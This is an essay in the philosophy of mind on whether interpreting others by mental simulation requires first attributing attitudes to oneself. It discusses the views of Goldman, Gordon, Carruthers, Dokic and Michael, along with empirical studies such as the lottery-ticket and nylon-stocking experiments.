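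Gordon also speculates, in an essay in the same anthology, that our brains represent other people as sets of changes to make to ourselves. On this view, we know how to turn ourselves into a friend in imagination, without keeping an inventory of his attitudes. This would help with the regress objection, because we can make a change without being able to describe the starting point, just as someone can take two steps to the left without knowing where she is standing.

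Ben Bayer's *Deflationary Naturalism About Belief* argues that Gordon describes changes that work, but doesn't explain how the hiker finds them or why he makes these changes and not others. Many different pretences would lead him to run from the dog. He might imagine that it had bitten him as a child, or that he had bet someone he could reach the car first.

Bayer then tries to help Gordon with a simpler case. A boulder hides the bear from one hiker, who walks on, while his friend can see both the boulder and the bear. The friend could imagine standing where the hiker is, seeing only a boulder, and so understand why the hiker isn't afraid. But Bayer asks why the friend would think to change his location in imagination. The obvious answer is that people's location affects what they can see, which affects what they know. Those are general facts about minds, and Gordon wanted to explain how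 children could first understand false beliefs without relying on any such theory.

Children seem to learn some of these facts early. Bayer cites a study in which most three-year-olds could say which of two characters knew what was in a box when only one had looked inside. In another study, some children could explain where people's knowledge came from but still failed a false-belief test. Bayer admits that it would be rash to conclude from this order alone that the earlier ability produces the later one. His main argument is that once the friend has this knowledge, he doesn't need to simulate. The friend can reason that people avoid the dangers they know about, that the hiker can't see the bear and so doesn't know about it, and that the hiker therefore walks on believing he is safe.

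The criticism is stronger when applied to choosing an adjustment than to working out its effects, because it is easier to imagine how a large dog would look to a short-sighted person at dusk than to derive it from general principles. Bayer's objection also gives little support to premise (1). Bayer's hiker uses facts about people in general, which he could learn and apply without asking what he himself believes. An interpreter might describe an adjustment by comparing the target with herself, as in "he sees less well than I do", but she could just as well say "he can't see beyond ten feet", which mentions only the target.

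### Dennett's suspension bridge

If an interpreter needs general knowledge to choose the inputs, she may need it for the rest of the procedure too. Daniel Dennett asked what would happen if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do when the wind blew. His answer would depend on how much he knew about the physics and engineering of bridges. He saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. If he is right, simulation collapses into theory-theory, because a person who pretends to be Karl is just applying a theory of Karl in the first person.

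Goldman replies by distinguishing two kinds of simulation. A *theory-driven* simulation, such as imagining the course of a storm or an economy, needs an accurate theory of the thing being simulated. A *process-driven* simulation doesn't need one, provided that the simulator starts in the same states as the target, or relevantly similar ones, and the same kind of process drives both. Dennett's decision-making probably works much like Karl's, so he can use it to simulate Karl without knowing how it works. He can't simulate a swaying bridge this way, because no process in his mind works like the bridge's.

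Pretend beliefs must also affect reasoning in much the way that real ones do. Goldman argues that we already depend on this when we plan. Someone who wonders what would happen if she missed the last train supposes that she has missed it and reasons about taxis, just as she would if it were true. He also cites experiments on mental imagery, in which people who rotated a shape in their imagination could judge whether it matched another almost as reliably as people who saw it turn. The planning example is more relevant, since the experiments show only that imagination can stand in for vision.

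Goldman uses an example from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport and arrive thirty minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. When people were asked who would be more upset, 96 per cent said Mr Tees. Goldman thinks they can't have had a tacit theory that covered this case, so they must have imagined themselves in each man's place. That doesn't follow, because near misses are familiar and people may well have learned that they feel worse.

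The distinction between theory-driven and process-driven simulation answers Dennett on how a simulation can run, but it doesn't explain how the simulator finds the right inputs. One of Goldman's two conditions is that she begins in the right states, and she may need a theory to find out which states those are. For example, an interpreter who chooses a blurred view because she knows how short sight affects people uses theory to set up the simulation, even if the rest is process-driven. Goldman allows for some mixture of theory and simulation. He thinks an interpreter who has run many similar simulations may rely on generalisations drawn from them and no longer simulate at all, though he still regards simulation as the source of her skill.

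How much of the dispute remains depends on what counts as a theory. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, Heal takes seriously the possibility that the dispute is illusory, and thinks this conclusion is harder to avoid than the philosopher Martin Davies had suggested. If having a mechanism that works like Karl's is enough for having a tacit theory of Karl, every successful simulator automatically has one. Goldman uses "theory" more strictly, to mean a set of general laws, and denies only that interpreters depend on such a set.

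### Predicting the price of a lottery ticket

Nichols, Stich, Leslie and Klein looked for an experimental way to tell whether people predict behaviour by simulation or by applying what they know about psychology. If people apply their knowledge, they should make mistakes when they don't know about a relevant psychological effect. If they simulate, this ignorance shouldn't matter, because the effect will occur in their own minds too. They called an ability *cognitively penetrable* if what people know or don't know about a subject affects how well they perform, and they took penetrability as evidence against simulation.

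They chose an effect that the psychologist Ellen Langer reported in 1975. Langer sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office, letting only some buyers choose their ticket. A few days later she offered to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had not.

Stich and Nichols first read a description of this study to a group of students, who predicted no significant difference. Harris and Goldman objected that the students had probably not put in the right pretend beliefs and desires. The students had heard about both conditions within a couple of minutes, whereas each of Langer's buyers had known only one and had kept the ticket for days. Stich and Nichols agreed that this criticism was fair.

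The new experiment removed the delay. Thirty people judged whether fifteen sentences were grammatical, and each received a ticket in a lottery for $30. The experimenter gave half of them a ticket each and let the other half pick one from three. About five minutes later, he asked what price they would accept for it. The people who were given a ticket asked for $1.60 on average and those who picked one asked for $6.29, a statistically significant difference.

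Other people then watched a videotape of an actor taking part and predicted his price. The two versions of the tape differed only in the first two minutes, when he either received a ticket or chose one. The 38 observers who saw him choose predicted $7.82 on average, and the 39 who saw him receive one predicted $9.37. A few predictions were absurdly high, so the experimenters recalculated without those above $15. The averages were then $4.62 with a choice and $3.47 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

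Nichols and colleagues argued that a simulation can go wrong in only two ways. The observers might have made decisions differently from the people they were simulating, but both groups came from the same population. The observers might also have put in the wrong attitudes, but they had watched the events as they happened, and those interviewed afterwards all remembered whether the actor had had a choice. The theory-theorist can easily explain the mistake by saying that everyday psychology contains nothing about this effect.

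The second possibility deserves more attention than they gave it. The observers knew that the actor had chosen a ticket, but they hadn't chosen one themselves. If choosing affects the price directly, and not by giving people a new belief or desire, no pretend belief or desire will reproduce that effect. The experiment would then show a limit on what people can put into a simulation, and the observers might still have tried to simulate.

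The effect has also been hard to replicate. In four experiments for *Choice or No Choice* (1995), Kühberger and colleagues consistently failed to find a difference under the conditions Nichols and his colleagues had used. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (1995), Nichols, Stich and Leslie agreed that the effect needed further study but stood by their argument, because their own participants had shown the effect and their observers had failed to predict it. That is true, but each group had only fifteen participants. If choice usually makes no difference to the price, the observers' prediction was correct for people in general, even though it was wrong for this unusual sample.

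In *Simulation and Cognitive Penetrability* (1996), Heal challenged the inference from penetrability. An interpreter's knowledge can affect a simulation by changing what she puts into it. If she learns that Karl's umbrella belongs to his friend, she will simulate him differently and may predict him better, but she is still simulating. Heal also argued that the mistakes in the lottery experiment don't count against her version of the theory. She thinks simulation applies mainly to transitions between attitudes that make sense given their content, such as Sven's conclusion about Maria. Asking four times as much for a ticket because you picked it yourself is irrational, so thinking carefully about lotteries would not lead anyone to predict it.

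In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) conceded the point about penetrability but called Heal's restriction of simulation to rational processes unprincipled. They concluded that people had applied the word "simulation" to so many different processes that it was no longer useful to ask which side had won the debate between simulation and theory. They thought that some of these processes clearly exist, but that simulation from pretend attitudes remains controversial.

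Their earlier experiment contains an example of each. The observers also predicted which sentences the actor would judge to be grammatical, and were right 84 per cent of the time. Nichols and his colleagues found it quite plausible that people make such predictions by simulation. The observers could listen to each sentence and notice whether it sounded right to them, without deciding what the actor believed or wanted.

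## Reading off the result: whether the simulator must identify its own state

A simulation ends with the interpreter in some state of mind. She has imagined being at Karl's door and has decided, in imagination, to take the umbrella. She must still reach a judgement about Karl from that state. If she must first recognise her own state as a decision, premise (1) of the regress objection is true of her, even if she found the right inputs without attributing anything to herself.

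An *output regress* would follow if she could recognise that state only by simulating herself. The second simulation would end in another state, which she would have to recognise by a third, and so on. This is a reconstruction, and it needs premise (2) as well as premise (1). An argument that Carruthers uses for another purpose suggests that simulation is unsuited to recognising the state. He says that simulation can reveal a passing thought only by working back from some behaviour that the thought would explain. A decision that the interpreter makes only in imagination leads to no behaviour, so she would have nothing to work back from. She could instead simulate herself forwards from the imagined situation, but that would repeat the first simulation and leave her with a second state to recognise. If she does recognise her state, she must do it in some other way.

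### Goldman's three stages

Goldman thinks that she must recognise it, and that she does so by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the account in his book *Simulating Minds* (2006) into three stages. Take the morning when a reliable friend wrongly tells Karl that it is raining:

1. *Simulation.* The interpreter supposes that she has only the friend's word to go on, and comes to believe, in imagination, that it is raining.
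2. *Introspection.* She detects this state in herself and classifies it as a belief.
3. *Judgement.* She judges that Karl believes it is raining.

The argument for the second stage is that being in a state differs from judging that someone is in it. Suppose Lisa sees John's disgusted face and feels slightly disgusted herself. To judge that John is disgusted, she also needs to have the concept of disgust and apply it to him. Goldman thinks she does this by first applying the concept to her own state.

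Goldman describes a mechanism that takes in the neural properties of a state and classifies the state, much as a thermometer takes in heat and gives a reading. The interpreter does not infer anything from her behaviour or run another simulation. Goldman therefore accepts premise (1) but rejects premise (2), and his interpreter finishes after three stages.

Premise (1) needs a small amendment to fit his account. The interpreter can see that the sky is clear, so she would be wrong about herself if she judged "I believe that it is raining". Before she attributes a real belief to Karl, she has to recognise an imagined one, which is a state of her own but not an attitude she holds.

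A separate internal marker for each of the many kinds of attitude would make the mechanism very complicated. John Michael's *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* describes Goldman's tentative solution, which uses three parameters: how certain the person is (the "doxastic" parameter), how good or bad the prospect seems to her (valence), and how her body feels. Hope would combine a positive valence with some uncertainty, and perhaps a faster heartbeat and an upright posture. Despair would combine a negative valence with near-certainty and its own bodily changes. Even with only three settings per parameter, there would be 27 combinations.

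### Causal role or feel

Carruthers's question for Goldman was whether the interpreter recognises her state by its causal role, which would be theory, or by how it feels.

In 1989 Goldman tried to avoid this choice by saying that we grasp mental concepts mainly from the first person, but also through their relations to what people perceive and do. Carruthers finds this "wholly unconvincing". If knowing those relations is part of having the concept, Goldman has adopted a theory-theory. If people learn the relations afterwards, the concept still depends only on how the state feels.

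Carruthers strengthens the second option before attacking it. People can think an unlimited number of thoughts, so they could hardly have a separate capacity to recognise each one. But conscious thoughts may be sentences that we imagine hearing, and we may recognise a sentence from the feel of its parts. Someone could then recognise a thought she had never had before, such as wondering whether there is a dragon on the roof.

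Carruthers has two counterexamples to this improved version. In one, a man on his way to a party thinks, "If the party is a bore I shall fall asleep." He may be predicting that he will nod off, or he may be forming a plan. The imagined sentence is the same either way. Carruthers says the man would know at once if he had formed an intention, but not because of any distinctive feeling. In the other, one person imagines the sentence "The dog bit the postman" and another imagines "The postman was bitten by the dog." The sentences feel different, but the two people have had the same thought.

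The party example depends on Carruthers's report of his own experience, and someone else might say that forming a plan comes with a feeling of resolve. The postman example is harder to answer. A defender could say that we recognise one thought by several feels, as we recognise a friend by her face or her voice. But then we need some way of knowing that the two feels go together. Carruthers thinks we know this because we know that changing a sentence from active to passive makes no significant difference to what the thought causes.

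Carruthers also argues that feelings would explain very little at first. To predict anything from a pretend intention, the interpreter would first have to discover that a certain feeling, accompanied by words such as "take the umbrella", usually comes before she takes an umbrella. Until then, she could say only that two feelings caused a third, which caused her to act. He thinks building a psychology on this basis is as implausible as building the world of physical objects out of patterns in our sensations.

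Goldman's 2006 mechanism avoids some of these problems because it responds to neural properties, which need not feel like anything. It could distinguish a plan from a prediction even if the two felt identical. Carruthers relies on much the same idea when he suggests that our cognitive systems can tell them apart by differences outside consciousness. The three parameters would be less help, because the man on his way to the party may be equally sure that he will fall asleep, and equally pleased about it, whether he plans to or only predicts it.

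But a mechanism can sort states correctly without explaining what anyone understands by "belief", just as a machine can sort coins by weight without knowing what money is. If understanding "belief" means knowing what beliefs typically cause, Carruthers is right that the interpreter needs a theory at the second stage. This would refute Goldman's claim that simulation is the basis of interpretation, but it would give the regress objection little support, because an interpreter who uses a theory to classify her state doesn't need an earlier simulation to do it.

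### Becoming Karl

Gordon thinks the second stage is unnecessary. On Goldman's account, the interpreter imagines herself in Karl's situation and then transfers the result to him. Gordon says she can instead imagine *being Karl* in that situation, as an actor becomes a character. While she does this, "I" refers to Karl. When she thinks "I'd better take the umbrella", she is already representing him, so she has no result of her own to transfer.

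She may still want to know what Karl believes. For this, Gordon uses an idea that the philosopher Gareth Evans put forward in 1982. If someone asks whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you think about the two cities. If you conclude that Manchester is bigger, you can say that you believe it, and if you have no idea, you have no belief either way. An *ascent routine* is the procedure of answering "Do I believe that p?" by answering "Is it the case that p?" Gordon proposes following it inside the pretence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "Reporting O's beliefs is just reporting what is there", where O is the other person and "there" is the world as that person finds it.

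On the morning of the false report, the interpreter would proceed like this:

1. She pretends to be Karl, who has not looked outside and has just heard from his friend. "I" now refers to Karl.
2. Within the pretence, she considers the weather. A reliable friend says it is raining, so it is raining.
3. Still as Karl, she asks, "Do I believe that it is raining?" She answers by asking whether it is raining. It is, so she says, "I believe that it is raining."
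4. She stops pretending and says, "Karl believes that it is raining."

Goldman and Gordon agree about the attribution and most of the steps that lead to it, but they disagree about the third step. Goldman's interpreter inspects a state of her own to find out what kind of state it is, whereas Gordon's interpreter thinks about the weather, *using* her trust in friends and what she knows about rain. Her conclusion contains the word "I", but she has attributed nothing to herself, because "I" refers to Karl there.

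### From pretending to asserting

The weak point is the fourth step. An actor who says "I believe that it is raining" on stage asserts nothing, and by the same reasoning the interpreter has not yet asserted anything about Karl. Carruthers raises this problem and suggests, on Gordon's behalf, that people who simulate have a basic disposition to change the pronoun when the pretence ends. After concluding "I believe that it is raining" as Karl, they are disposed to say "He believes that it is raining" as themselves.

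This looks like an inference from the interpreter to Karl after all. Changing the pronoun leads to a true statement only if Karl resembles her in the relevant ways. Carruthers thinks Gordon should admit to a tacit inference, since such an inference doesn't require introspection or a prior concept of belief. If Goldman is right about the rule that other people are psychologically like oneself, the interpreter doesn't have to believe the rule to follow it either.

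A disposition explains why the interpreter says what she does about Karl, but it doesn't show whether she is entitled to say it. In *Simulation vs. Theory-Theory*, Julien Deonna and Bence Nanay ask how imagining someone's situation can be a reason for attributing a mental state to them. On the "pure" view, it can be a reason because it is a reliable guide. Imagination in general is not reliable (few people could picture their future grandchildren correctly), but imagining another person's situation may be, if the two minds are similar enough. On the "hybrid" view, the interpreter also needs some general representation, possibly unconscious, of how what she imagines is connected to the states she attributes. They count Gordon's view as pure and argue that the choice between the two views depends partly on one's general theory of justification.

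For a reliabilist, then, the interpreter can be justified in changing the pronoun without attributing anything to herself. Someone who thinks she must be able to defend the change will ask her for a reason. If she answers, "Karl and I both trust our friends", she attributes trust to herself, which brings premise (1) back as a claim about justification. But she could instead answer, "People generally trust their friends", which is a piece of theory and does not mention her.

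Dokic, in *Mental Simulation and the Reification of Beliefs*, accepts the objection to Gordon and suggests a different way of getting from pretence to assertion. A child who is pretending that a banana is a telephone can say, "I am holding a banana, but in the game, I am holding a telephone." The words "in the game" mark what follows as part of the pretence, so the child can talk about the pretence without being confused about the banana. In the same way, the interpreter can say, "The sky is clear, but according to Karl, it is raining," and thereby assert something about the real world. Dokic calls this the "quasi-modal" account, because "according to Karl" behaves like "it is possible that" in modal logic. Just as we can say that rain is possible without mentioning possible worlds, the interpreter can say how things are according to Karl without mentioning any state inside him. She does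 need to understand "according to", which Dokic regards as a psychological concept. He thinks there is no hope for the more radical view that people can attribute beliefs without any psychological concepts.

### Hope and despair

Evans's question works well for belief, but it is less clear what to ask to find out whether one hopes for something. In Michael's example, Sammy says, "The Yankees will win," and Gertrude realises that he is in despair about it. She therefore expects him to react differently to an offer of champagne, or to news that the Yankees have unexpectedly lost, than if he were hopeful or merely making a prediction. All three attitudes have the same content, so an interpreter who only repeats that content from Sammy's point of view cannot tell them apart. According to Michael, this is the convincing part of Goldman's case for introspection. Carruthers has made the same complaint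 about decisions, intentions, wondering, supposing and fearing.

In his reply, *Ascent routines for propositional attitudes* (2007), Gordon describes an ascent routine more generally, as reusing the process that produces some simpler utterance. He claims to have an algorithm for finding a suitable utterance for any attitude, and says that research on how children first use words for attitudes supports his account. Carruthers, describing Gordon's view, explains how this could work for desires. Children express what they want before they can describe themselves as wanting it, and adults can then train them to put "I want" in front of those expressions.

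The idea extends fairly easily to Karl. Suppose he has planned a picnic. The interpreter, as Karl, looks at the forecast and says, "Oh no, it's going to rain." She can then say, "I'm afraid it's going to rain," without examining her fear, since the same imagined fear could produce both remarks.

The simulator can also treat Goldman's parameters as questions about the world. As Karl, she can ask how likely it is to rain and whether that would be a good thing. If rain is almost certain and would ruin the day, she can conclude that Karl is in despair, and if it is uncertain and his garden needs it, that he is hopeful. To do this she must know that despair goes with near-certainty about something bad, which is general knowledge about an attitude. So she may need some theory, but she doesn't have to identify a state of her own. Bodily feelings are the hardest of the three parameters to handle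 this way, because she can't learn that Karl's heart is racing by asking about the weather.

### Michael's compromise

Michael agrees with Goldman that something like these parameters distinguishes one attitude from another, but denies that we have to introspect them. He takes his alternative from Wittgenstein. Someone who screams "That hurts!" when a knife goes into his leg does not examine his pain first. Someone who says cautiously, "I believe Stockholm is larger than Oslo", may be expressing uncertainty without having detected it. In both cases the words come from the state as directly as a facial expression does. This view is called *expressivism* about self-ascription, and Michael regards the ascent routine as one version of it.

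His evidence mostly concerns certainty. Psychologists call the cues that help us judge how good an answer is or how hard something will be to remember "epistemic feelings". A cue of uncertainty can make an animal hesitate or look for more information. Species that show no sign of understanding minds respond to such cues, so creatures don't need mental concepts to use them.

A 2007 experiment by Persaud and colleagues provides a more direct test. In one task, participants drew cards from packs with different payoffs and then bet on their choices. They said they were guessing but did better than chance. They bet no more on their good choices than on their bad ones, so their hunches seem to have affected what they chose but not how they bet. Michael acknowledges that this favours Goldman, since the hunches did not affect the bets while the participants were unaware of them.

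In another condition, participants first rated the packs from −10 to +10 and said which one they would pick if they could have only one. Their bets then matched their performance much better. Michael interprets this to mean that they became aware of their hunches indirectly, by ranking the packs and predicting their own behaviour.

Of the two questions in that condition, rating a pack is about the world, as an ascent routine requires, while saying which pack you would pick is about yourself. If the second question was the one that helped, the experiment is less useful to Gordon. The improvement also doesn't rule out introspection, because either question could have prompted people to look inward. And since people were betting on their own choices, the experiment is only indirect evidence about how anyone interprets another person.

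Michael's account of valence and bodily feelings relies on research showing that observing or thinking about other people's emotions can activate some of the same systems as having those emotions. If seeing Karl's gloomy face makes the interpreter slightly gloomy, this may change what she expects him to do without her noticing it, which would explain how she anticipates his behavior. To say that he is *gloomy*, she still needs a way to get from her mood to the word, and Michael holds that the word expresses the mood.

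### Whether "I believe" can be wrong

An interpreter who relies on ascent routines will never find that one of her present beliefs is false. Whenever she thinks it is raining, she says "I believe that it is raining", and whenever she thinks it isn't, she says she doesn't believe it. Yet anyone who understands what a belief is can see that her own beliefs might be mistaken. Dokic's minimal requirement for having the concept of belief is being able to make sense of "Possibly, I believe that p, but it is not the case that p" for at least some ordinary claims.

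Gordon acknowledges that a person cannot understand that her present beliefs may be false as long as she finds out what they are by asking what the facts are. His remedy is to put one simulation inside another. The interpreter pretends to be Karl, for whom it is raining, and then, as Karl, simulates herself. From Karl's position, her view that the sky is clear is only one view among others. Gordon also thinks she could learn from her own mistakes. A child who remembers seeing a rock, and has since learned that it was a sponge, can imagine looking back on her present opinions in the same way.

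On Dokic's account, the interpreter who follows Gordon's remedy ends up thinking something like, "The sky is clear, but according to Karl, it is raining, and according to me (as he sees it), the sky is clear." Dokic argues that the interpreter can think this without accepting that Karl's view is possible, just as people can say how things are according to someone who thinks that the square root of 4 is 3 without treating that as a possibility. The interpreter has understood that Karl thinks she is wrong, but not yet that she might *be* wrong, whatever Karl or anyone else thinks.

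He supports this with a comparison to the logic of tense. "In the future, Brown is ill" means that Brown will be ill. "In the future, it is now the case that Brown is ill" means that at some later time it will be true that Brown is ill today. The word "now" still refers to the moment of speaking, even inside a phrase about the future, which suggests that the speaker is referring to a particular time after all. Similarly, "according to me" has to refer to the interpreter's actual view, even inside a phrase about Karl's view. Dokic cannot see how to explain this without treating her view as something she can refer to.

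Dokic therefore thinks our ordinary concept treats beliefs as things that can exist whether or not they are true. On this view, to say that Karl believes it is raining is to say that there is a belief that is true if and only if it is raining. The interpreter can then say of her own belief, "It is true, but it might have been false." Simulation alone doesn't provide this idea, so Dokic concedes an important point to theory-theory. He prefers to see the quasi-modal account as incomplete rather than wrong. He also points out that his argument does not show that we know beliefs directly through introspection. So even if he is right, premise (1) does not follow. An interpreter may need a theory to have the full concept of belief, but she does not have to find a belief in herself before she can attribute one to Karl.

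Carruthers also objects more generally that, with the ascent routines and simulation Gordon allows himself, a child could come to think of a belief as the state that tends to make people say "p" or "I believe that p". Carruthers considers this close to behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. The child would have no idea that she often goes through trains of thought, and no way of learning about thoughts that never lead to action. People plainly do know about such thoughts, so Gordon's account cannot fully explain self-knowledge. But Gordon doesn't need a full explanation to resist the regress. The regress depends on whether someone who lacked this knowledge could still interpret Karl, and Carruthers's objection does not show that she couldn't.

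### Facts that belong to nobody

In his 2025 article, Gordon describes a brain mechanism that would make Goldman's second stage unnecessary. He thinks the system we use for planning our own actions can also run in reverse, from someone else's action to the facts and goals behind it. He calls this *inverse planning*, a term he takes from Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe. In their account, the brain reverses a *theory* of planning, although they say reversing the planning system itself would explain their data just as well.

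Gordon now suggests that the same facts feed into the system for both the interpreter and Karl. If there is a puddle in the path, the system must represent the puddle, but it need not record whose fact this is. He calls this *agent-neutral coding*. The interpreter does not copy her own beliefs and assign them to Karl. The system assigns the fact to neither of them until something forces it to distinguish the two.

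A surprising action can do that. Suppose a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into a deep puddle. The interpreter makes sense of this by disconnecting the puddle from her reconstruction of his plan, which Gordon calls "decoupling". This is enough to represent him as ignorant of the puddle, but to represent a false belief she must also add an "as if" fact. On the morning when Karl believes his friend, she would disconnect the clear sky and add rain, and his taking an umbrella would then make sense.

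One argument for this proposal is that it is economical. Gordon compares it to video compression, which saves space by recording only the differences between one frame and the next. He also cites experiments in which watching someone else move interferes with one's own movements, especially if the other person is reaching for a visible goal. This suggests that planning and interpretation compete for the same resources in the brain. The experiments support the idea that we reuse the planning system, but a brain that reuses it could still classify the result by introspection. The appeal to economy shows that this extra stage would be wasteful if the brain could manage without it.

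Agent-neutral coding also applies more clearly to the inputs of a simulation than to its result. Gordon says that beliefs can remain unassigned, "unlike intentions and motor plans". The exception makes sense because if the interpreter could not tell whether the plan to take the umbrella was hers or Karl's, she might take the umbrella herself. When she simulates an action, the result is such a plan, so something must mark it as Karl's.

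This doesn't necessarily require her to judge "I am in a state of intending". On a natural extension of Gordon's view, a plan could count as Karl's because it affects what she expects from him without making her reach for the umbrella. She would then be tracking whose plan it is without classifying what kind of state it is. To say that Karl intends to take the umbrella, she can use an ascent routine.

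### How much each view requires

Of these authors, only Goldman requires the interpreter to classify one of her own states each time she simulates someone. The others require her to *use* her attitudes, and they differ in what else they require.

| View | How she gets from the result to Karl | Reliance on her own attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's three stages | She classifies the result by introspection and attributes it to Karl | Self-attributing, at least of a pretend attitude |
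| Gordon's ascent routine | As Karl, she answers a question about the world, then changes the pronoun | Using |
| Michael's compromise | She expresses the result without detecting it | Using |
| Dokic's quasi-modal account | She says how things are "according to Karl" | Using, plus a theory of belief for the full concept |
| Gordon's agent-neutral coding | She reconstructs his plan from shared facts, correcting them where necessary | Using |

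Carruthers treats simulation only as a supplement to theory, so he does not fit neatly into the table. When his interpreter simulates Karl, Carruthers would expect her to recognise any conscious result as a state with a certain causal role.

None of these views requires an interpreter to *know* her own mind in order to interpret someone else. But Goldman's interpreter must still classify her states correctly if she is to be right about Karl. If she mistakes an imagined dread of rain for hope, she will say that Karl is hopeful. Gordon's interpreter cannot make exactly that mistake, but she can forget to set aside something she knows, such as that the sky is clear, and expect Karl to leave his umbrella behind. People often assume in this way that others know what they know. These mistakes don't support Gordon's view over Goldman's, because they can happen just as easily at Goldman's first stage.

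A better test case would be someone who could reason normally within a pretence but could not classify her own states by introspection. Goldman's model implies that she could not use simulation to judge what Karl believes. If Gordon is right, she could do this about as well as anyone else.

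## How interpreters know their own attitudes

Premise (2) of the regress objection says that self-attribution uses the same method as attribution to others, and so needs an earlier self-attribution. Gilbert Ryle accepted the claim about method more fully than almost anyone. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he wrote that "John Doe's ways of finding out about John Doe" are in principle the same as his ways of finding out about Richard Roe. Doe watches what each of them says and does, and usually does better with himself because he is better placed to watch.

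Ryle's view doesn't lead to a regress, because the second half of premise (2) follows from the first half only if premise (1) is also true. Doe can notice himself picking up an umbrella without any prior opinion about his own mind. So even if self-knowledge is a kind of interpretation, whether it leads to a regress depends on what that interpretation starts from.

Many philosophers reject the first half too. If Karl says that he wants to stay dry, we presume that he is right, but we don't presume this of a neighbour who says the same about him. This is *first-person authority*. Davidson (2001), whose collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* includes two essays on the subject from the 1980s, stresses that such authority does not make anyone infallible. Other people's evidence can show that Karl is wrong about what he wants. But he keeps a special claim to be right about his attitudes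 even after a mistake, whereas an eyewitness who turns out to be short-sighted loses his credibility. Karl doesn't normally base what he says about his attitudes on evidence, and it would usually be odd to ask him for any.

Davidson thinks this lack of evidence needs explaining. Claims made without evidence are not generally more trustworthy than claims made with it. And if an interpreter applies "believes" to Karl because of what he does, and to herself on no such basis, it isn't obvious that the word means the same thing both times. Anyone who says self-attribution works differently therefore has to explain why the two procedures produce judgements about the same kind of state.

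### Inner perception and self-interpretation

Goldman's mechanism, which classifies a person's states by their neural properties, makes self-attribution a kind of inner perception. Nichols and Stich proposed a simpler one in 2003, the Monitoring Mechanism. *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief* (Peters 2018) describes it as copying a representation from the "Belief Box" (Nichols and Stich's name for whatever holds a person's beliefs), putting "I believe that" in front of it, and placing the result back in the box. The interpreter gets from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" without observing or inferring anything.

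Peters objects that the mechanism must also deal with suppositions and doubts, and that Nichols and Stich don't explain how it keeps track of which box a representation came from. Goldman's neural patterns might solve this, but then something must link a particular pattern to the concept of belief. While the interpreter is thinking about the rain, she is aware only of the rain, so it is hard to see how she could learn the link. Perhaps the link is innate. If such a mechanism exists, premise (2) is false, and she can attribute a belief to herself in a single step.

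Nichols and Stich also thought that some people can interpret others but can't identify their own states. They pointed to people with schizophrenia who feel that something else controls their actions, and who seem to have trouble attributing states to themselves but not to others. This would be a problem for Goldman if those people were interpreting others by simulation. However, Peters reports that critics have found flaws in this reading of the data, so this evidence can't settle much.

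In 1996 Carruthers compared self-knowledge to reading an X-ray. A trained doctor can see a tumour where others see a blur. She makes no conscious inference, but she could not see it *as* a tumour without her medical knowledge. Similarly, Carruthers thought, an interpreter can recognise without conscious inference that she has just judged that it is raining, though the state she recognises is defined by its role in a theory of the mind. He applied this only to passing events such as judging and deciding. To find out whether she has a lasting belief, the interpreter uses an ascent routine, in which she answers a question about the world and then recognises the judgement she has made. She needs a theory to do this, but not an earlier self-attribution.

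By 2011 Carruthers had come to think that we always attribute such attitudes to ourselves by interpretation. According to his *interpretive sensory-access theory*, people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others, but in their own case it also receives their inner speech, mental images and feelings. If the interpreter silently says "It's raining" to herself, the faculty processes this much as it would if Karl said it aloud, and attributes to her the belief that it's raining.

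This view comes closest to premise (2), since it makes the method the same in both cases. Yet it produces no regress, because the faculty starts from an imagined sentence and the interpreter doesn't first have to judge that she believes or wants anything. The faculty also relies on general principles, such as that people's assertions usually express their beliefs. Those principles would lead to a regress only if she had to identify her own attitudes before she could learn them.

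### Reasons that people make up

Carruthers's evidence includes studies of *confabulation*, in which people sincerely give false explanations of what they did. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known example in 1977. In what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

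In 1996 Carruthers explained such results by saying that the reasoning behind the choice was unconscious. The shoppers knew that there must be some explanation, so they constructed one afterwards, using either theory or a simulation of themselves. He later went further, arguing that people who confabulate feel that they are reporting their attitudes directly, so that feeling is no evidence that anyone ever does. A theory with only an interpretive faculty is also simpler than one that adds an introspective faculty. Peters replies that the experiments show at most that people *often* lack direct access to their attitudes. Simplicity supports the single faculty only if the alternative has nothing else in its favour.

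The stockings experiment also tests whether people know what caused their attitudes, which is a different matter from first-person authority about the attitudes themselves. A shopper who says "I think this pair is the best" may be right that she thinks so. Her mistake is about what caused her to think it. Davidson separates these questions when he discusses someone who claims to have noticed that a house is on fire. The speaker has special authority about whether he believes that the house is on fire, but none about whether it is, and responsibility for the claim that the fire caused his belief is "mixed and complex". An interpreter who wants to know what Karl wants may need to know only what her own attitudes are, if she needs any knowledge of herself.

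### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explains authority differently. He also starts from the ascent routine, but emphasises that someone who uses it is often making up her mind. When the interpreter weighs the dark clouds against an optimistic forecast and concludes that it will rain, she comes to believe that it will. She can speak with authority about this belief for much the same reason that she can about a decision she has just made.

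A man's therapist might convince him that he believes he is a failure, even though he sees no reason to call his life a failure when he thinks about it. He may well know that he has this belief, but only from evidence, as he might know about a friend's belief. Moran's account implies that he lacks authority about it, because he can't reach the belief by considering whether it is true. Premise (2) may be partly right about him, since he is interpreting himself. It is wrong about the ordinary case, because there the interpreter is thinking about the clouds rather than interpreting himself.

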